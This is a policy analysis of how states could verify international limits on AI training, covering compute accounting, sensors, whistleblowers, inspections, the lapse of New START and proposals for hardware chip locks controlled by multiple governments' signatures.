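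Inspectors do not need to read any code to check whether a data centre is set up to train large models. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data at high speed, whereas running a finished model takes far fewer. Technicians could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips with only slow connections between the groups. Scher and Thiergart think that existing equipment would be enough and that inspectors and cameras could check the cables. The method will fail if researchers learn to train large models over slow connections.

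In a more exact method, the data centre's operator logs what its chips compute, and a verifier repeats small, randomly chosen parts of the work to see whether the results match. The verifier then totals the confirmed work and calculates whether enough chip time is unaccounted for to allow a banned training run.

Even a small gap in an operator's records could hide a run at the proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. On the figures in the draft by Scher and colleagues, such a run takes roughly 280,000 chip-hours on H100s, or about 4 per cent of the 7.2 million that a data centre with 10,000 H100s has in a 30-day month. An honest operator's records can also contain gaps of that size, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example given by Scher and Thiergart, an operator reports a run of 10²⁵ operations although the chips performed 50 per cent more.

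Sensors can check the records against the power that chips draw or the data they exchange. Baker and colleagues warn that precise monitoring might take a sensor for every chip, or millions of devices, and that the best network sensors require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. They expect that, until research advances substantially, states will be able to get around both these sensors and the security features built into chips.

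Repeating another country's training work also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it. Scher and Thiergart allow one to six years for building one. Somebody has to own, guard and pay for it, so this part of record-keeping most needs a joint body. If that body closed, the sensors could keep running, but neither side could fully check the other's logs.

The reports disagree about how soon states could verify limits on AI training. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think that verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon. Much of the disagreement is about how much intrusion a government would accept. Harack and colleagues assume that verification has to protect even military and intelligence secrets, but an inspector who may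 read the code can do without much of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart's estimate therefore depends more on the host government's consent.

### People who talk

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. A big AI project typically employs hundreds of people, and it is difficult to keep them all quiet. Scher and Thiergart propose interviews in neutral places and asylum for people who report violations. Any government can offer asylum and a reward without a council decision, but the country hosting a project can forbid interviews and stop its scientists from travelling.

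A single defector can help inspectors a great deal. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq gave UN inspectors a large collection of documents about its banned weapons. But another Iraqi, code-named Curveball, later made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which the United States cited in its case for war in 2003. Informants are most useful for telling inspectors where to look, but someone still has to inspect the site.

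### Inspections by an international secretariat

Verification by a secretariat is the method most vulnerable to obstruction by a dissenting power. The secretariat needs a budget and a director, and under the draft AI treaties it also needs a council decision before each challenge inspection. Even if the council votes in favour, its inspectors may be denied access, as the IAEA found in Iran.

The secretariat's advantage is that other countries are more likely to believe its findings than a single government's. If American inspectors report a hidden computing cluster in China, Brazil has to decide whether to believe the United States. A report by a mixed international team gives Brazil a better reason to act. In a dispute between the United States and China, however, each would probably rely on its own evidence whatever the secretariat reported.

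### What happened to New START

The United States and Russia verified their nuclear arms treaties without an international agency. The last of these, New START, took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when missiles moved, and could each make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. A joint commission discussed problems but could not overrule either side.

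The treaty gave each side a fixed number of inspections by right, so neither had to prove a suspicion or win a vote first. This worked well for nine years. The two sides had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when both governments suspended them because of the pandemic.

The inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions hindered its inspectors. It then called off a meeting of the joint commission. The twice-yearly data exchanges continued for two and a half years after the inspections stopped, until September 2022, and the notifications continued until President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. The United States stopped supplying its data that March and its notifications in June. Russia said that it would respect the treaty's limits and keep giving notice of missile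 launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

For the treaty's last three years, each side therefore had to rely mainly on its satellites and intelligence services. Analysts can count silos and submarines in satellite images, but not the warheads on each missile. In its report covering 2024, the US State Department wrote that it could not confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit slightly at times, but not on a large scale.

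New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump first called this a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired he rejected an extension and called for a new treaty. The following week Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. By then the limits were only a political commitment, without inspections or data exchange. The treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites had also lapsed.

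New START partly supports the case for verification by the parties themselves. The system needed no budget vote or director, and parts of it survived the first two years of a very bad period in relations between the United States and Russia. But it could not survive one party's refusal to take part. An international agency would probably have fared no better, since Russia could have turned away its inspectors too.

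The comparison also makes AI verification look better than it is in one respect, because data on AI could go out of date sooner. Missiles and submarines take years to build, so data from 2022 were still a fair guide in 2025. A government that already had AI chips could begin a banned training run the day after the inspectors left.

### Keys to each other's chips

Some researchers want to deter refusal by designing chips that require consent to operate. Finke describes a scenario in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them, but he assumes in his own analysis that they cannot.

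*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small security processor that sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case and controls what the chip may do. The processor accepts new rules only if they carry the digital signatures of a chosen group of states, the "approvers". A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, and the chips lock if the approvers have not all signed a new set by then.

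This builds a reverse veto into the chips, which stop unless every approver signs. One approver can therefore stop them, just as one permanent member could end sanctions relief under snapback. Russia could deny that snapback had happened and keep trading with Iran, but disputing the law would not keep a locked chip running. Everyone can also see whether the chips work, which removes the disagreement over whether the measure is in force. But the lock cannot show whether the state that withheld its signature had a good reason.

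Scher and Thiergart discuss a simpler version, in which a licence lets a particular chip run for a set time or a set number of operations. A regulator or the rival government signs the licence, and a courier can deliver it on a drive, so the data centre can stay off the internet. If everybody's chips depend on the same set of rules, a state that refuses to sign also stops its own chips, but with a separate licence for each chip, China could shut down American data centres and leave its own running.

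The number of required signatures determines how much power each state has. If *n* states can sign and the chips need *k* signatures, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop them. With four states, one refusal is enough if all four have to sign, two if three have to sign, and four if any single signature will do. Aarne and Petrie consider the single-signature rule for operating licences, because all the major states would then have to agree before any of them lost the use of its chips. If only the United States and China can sign, the only options are to require both signatures, which lets each state stop the other's chips, or to require one, which lets each license its own chips indefinitely.

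### Objections to the keys

A government might withhold its signature because of a false accusation or an honest mistake, and by then hospitals and banks may depend on the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that expired chips could fall back on basic rules that still allow small computations and perhaps models already known to be safe. This would limit the harm, but they expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. Baker and colleagues recommend milder steps before any shutdown, such as requests for clarification and focused investigations. These steps help only if a government must take them before it can refuse to sign.

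Deliberate coercion is harder to prevent. A state could refuse to sign until it got its way on tariffs or Taiwan. Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old rules when they cannot all agree on new ones. But with three approvers, two could still join forces against the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly keep some of its chips on the old ones.

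The paper also considers the opposite view, that the veto is desirable because AI development affects everybody and should proceed only with the consent of all the major powers. This is reasonable for chips used to train new models, if engineers can separate them from other chips, but much less persuasive for chips used to schedule operations in a hospital.

Hacking makes coercion more dangerous. A state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign, while its own kept working. Chip makers' security record is not reassuring. Baker and colleagues cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in the relevant security technologies of Intel and AMD. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the devices would have to be open to public inspection and able to resist tampering by states, though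 early versions may fall short on security.

Aarne and Petrie propose that rival blocs each supply a security processor and that the chip lock itself if the two processors disagree. They want inspectors to test about one finished device in a thousand. If a fraction *p* of devices is tested, the chance of catching at least one of *n* sabotaged devices is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided the test recognises sabotage. At one in a thousand, this is 63 per cent for 1,000 sabotaged devices, over 99 per cent for 5,000 and 1 per cent for ten. Sampling could therefore expose sabotage of a whole data centre's chips, but it would probably miss sabotage of just a few devices, and one may be enough to steal a model. The tests also need inspectors at the factories, so the scheme would still require consent.

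According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the case should be able to disable the chip permanently if it detects tampering. This strengthens the lock, but a faulty sensor could then destroy an expensive chip.

Governments may reject the idea entirely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a related mechanism that would automatically destroy or lock important American assets if the United States struck first with AI-derived weapons. According to the paper, the United States seems very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and it is far from obvious that it should. Aarne and Petrie likewise doubt that governments would adopt anything like their proposal unless they came to see AI as comparable in danger to nuclear technology.

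Baker and colleagues propose a compromise in which each country's chips would need regular licences, issued by a few designated chips belonging to that country. A rival would monitor all communication with those few chips, so it would learn which chips were running but could not stop them. This gives up most of the enforcement, but a government is more likely to accept the arrangement because it would risk only some secrecy.

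The hardware does not yet exist in a form that rival states could trust. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing the secure processors and cases would take two to five years. Licences on existing chips might take one to three years, but Scher and Thiergart think they are very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state. Some versions could be added to chips already in use, which could avoid the cost of replacing them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Most of these estimates count from the start of serious work, so they do not get shorter while governments wait.

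Even a perfect lock on chips might make an agreement less stable. Aarne and Petrie argue that under an agreement based on verification alone, a government that catches a rival cheating can abandon the limits at once. If its chips are locked, it first has to find a way to unlock them, which gives the rival a longer lead. They therefore think verification without locks would probably be more stable, unless a very short violation could do decisive damage.

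### What to share and what to keep

Some tasks need a common answer, so they are worth giving to a shared body. It can decide which chips count as AI chips, test sensor designs and run the data centre where both sides check records. It can also keep the common register and publish findings that other countries might believe. If the body stops working, the definitions become outdated and disputed records stay unchecked, but the parties can still monitor each other for a time.

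The parties should collect the evidence themselves as far as possible. Each should run its own satellites, send its own resident inspectors and shelter its own informants. Cameras and sensors should send their data directly to both governments. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body passes everything on, so a budget dispute or a vacant director's post could stop governments from receiving the information.

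Access should be a right under the treaty, as it was under New START. Drafters could turn the same draft's cap on challenge inspections into an entitlement, so that each party could demand up to 20 a year without a vote. The treaty could also define a refusal as a breach, an option Baker and colleagues mention. A government could still keep inspectors out, but the other parties would not need a council decision to establish that it had breached the treaty.

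A first agreement should leave out keys that can stop a rival's chips. If states adopt such keys later, they should start with chips used for training and require more than one refusal to stop a chip, which is possible only with at least three approvers.

This division favours the United States and China, which have the means to monitor each other. India or the Netherlands would depend on the shared body or on what a friendly great power chose to reveal. Those disclosures would be as easy to dismiss as the reports of the states that monitor North Korea sanctions. Smaller parties therefore have good reason to ask for places on the resident inspection teams, where their own citizens could see the evidence.
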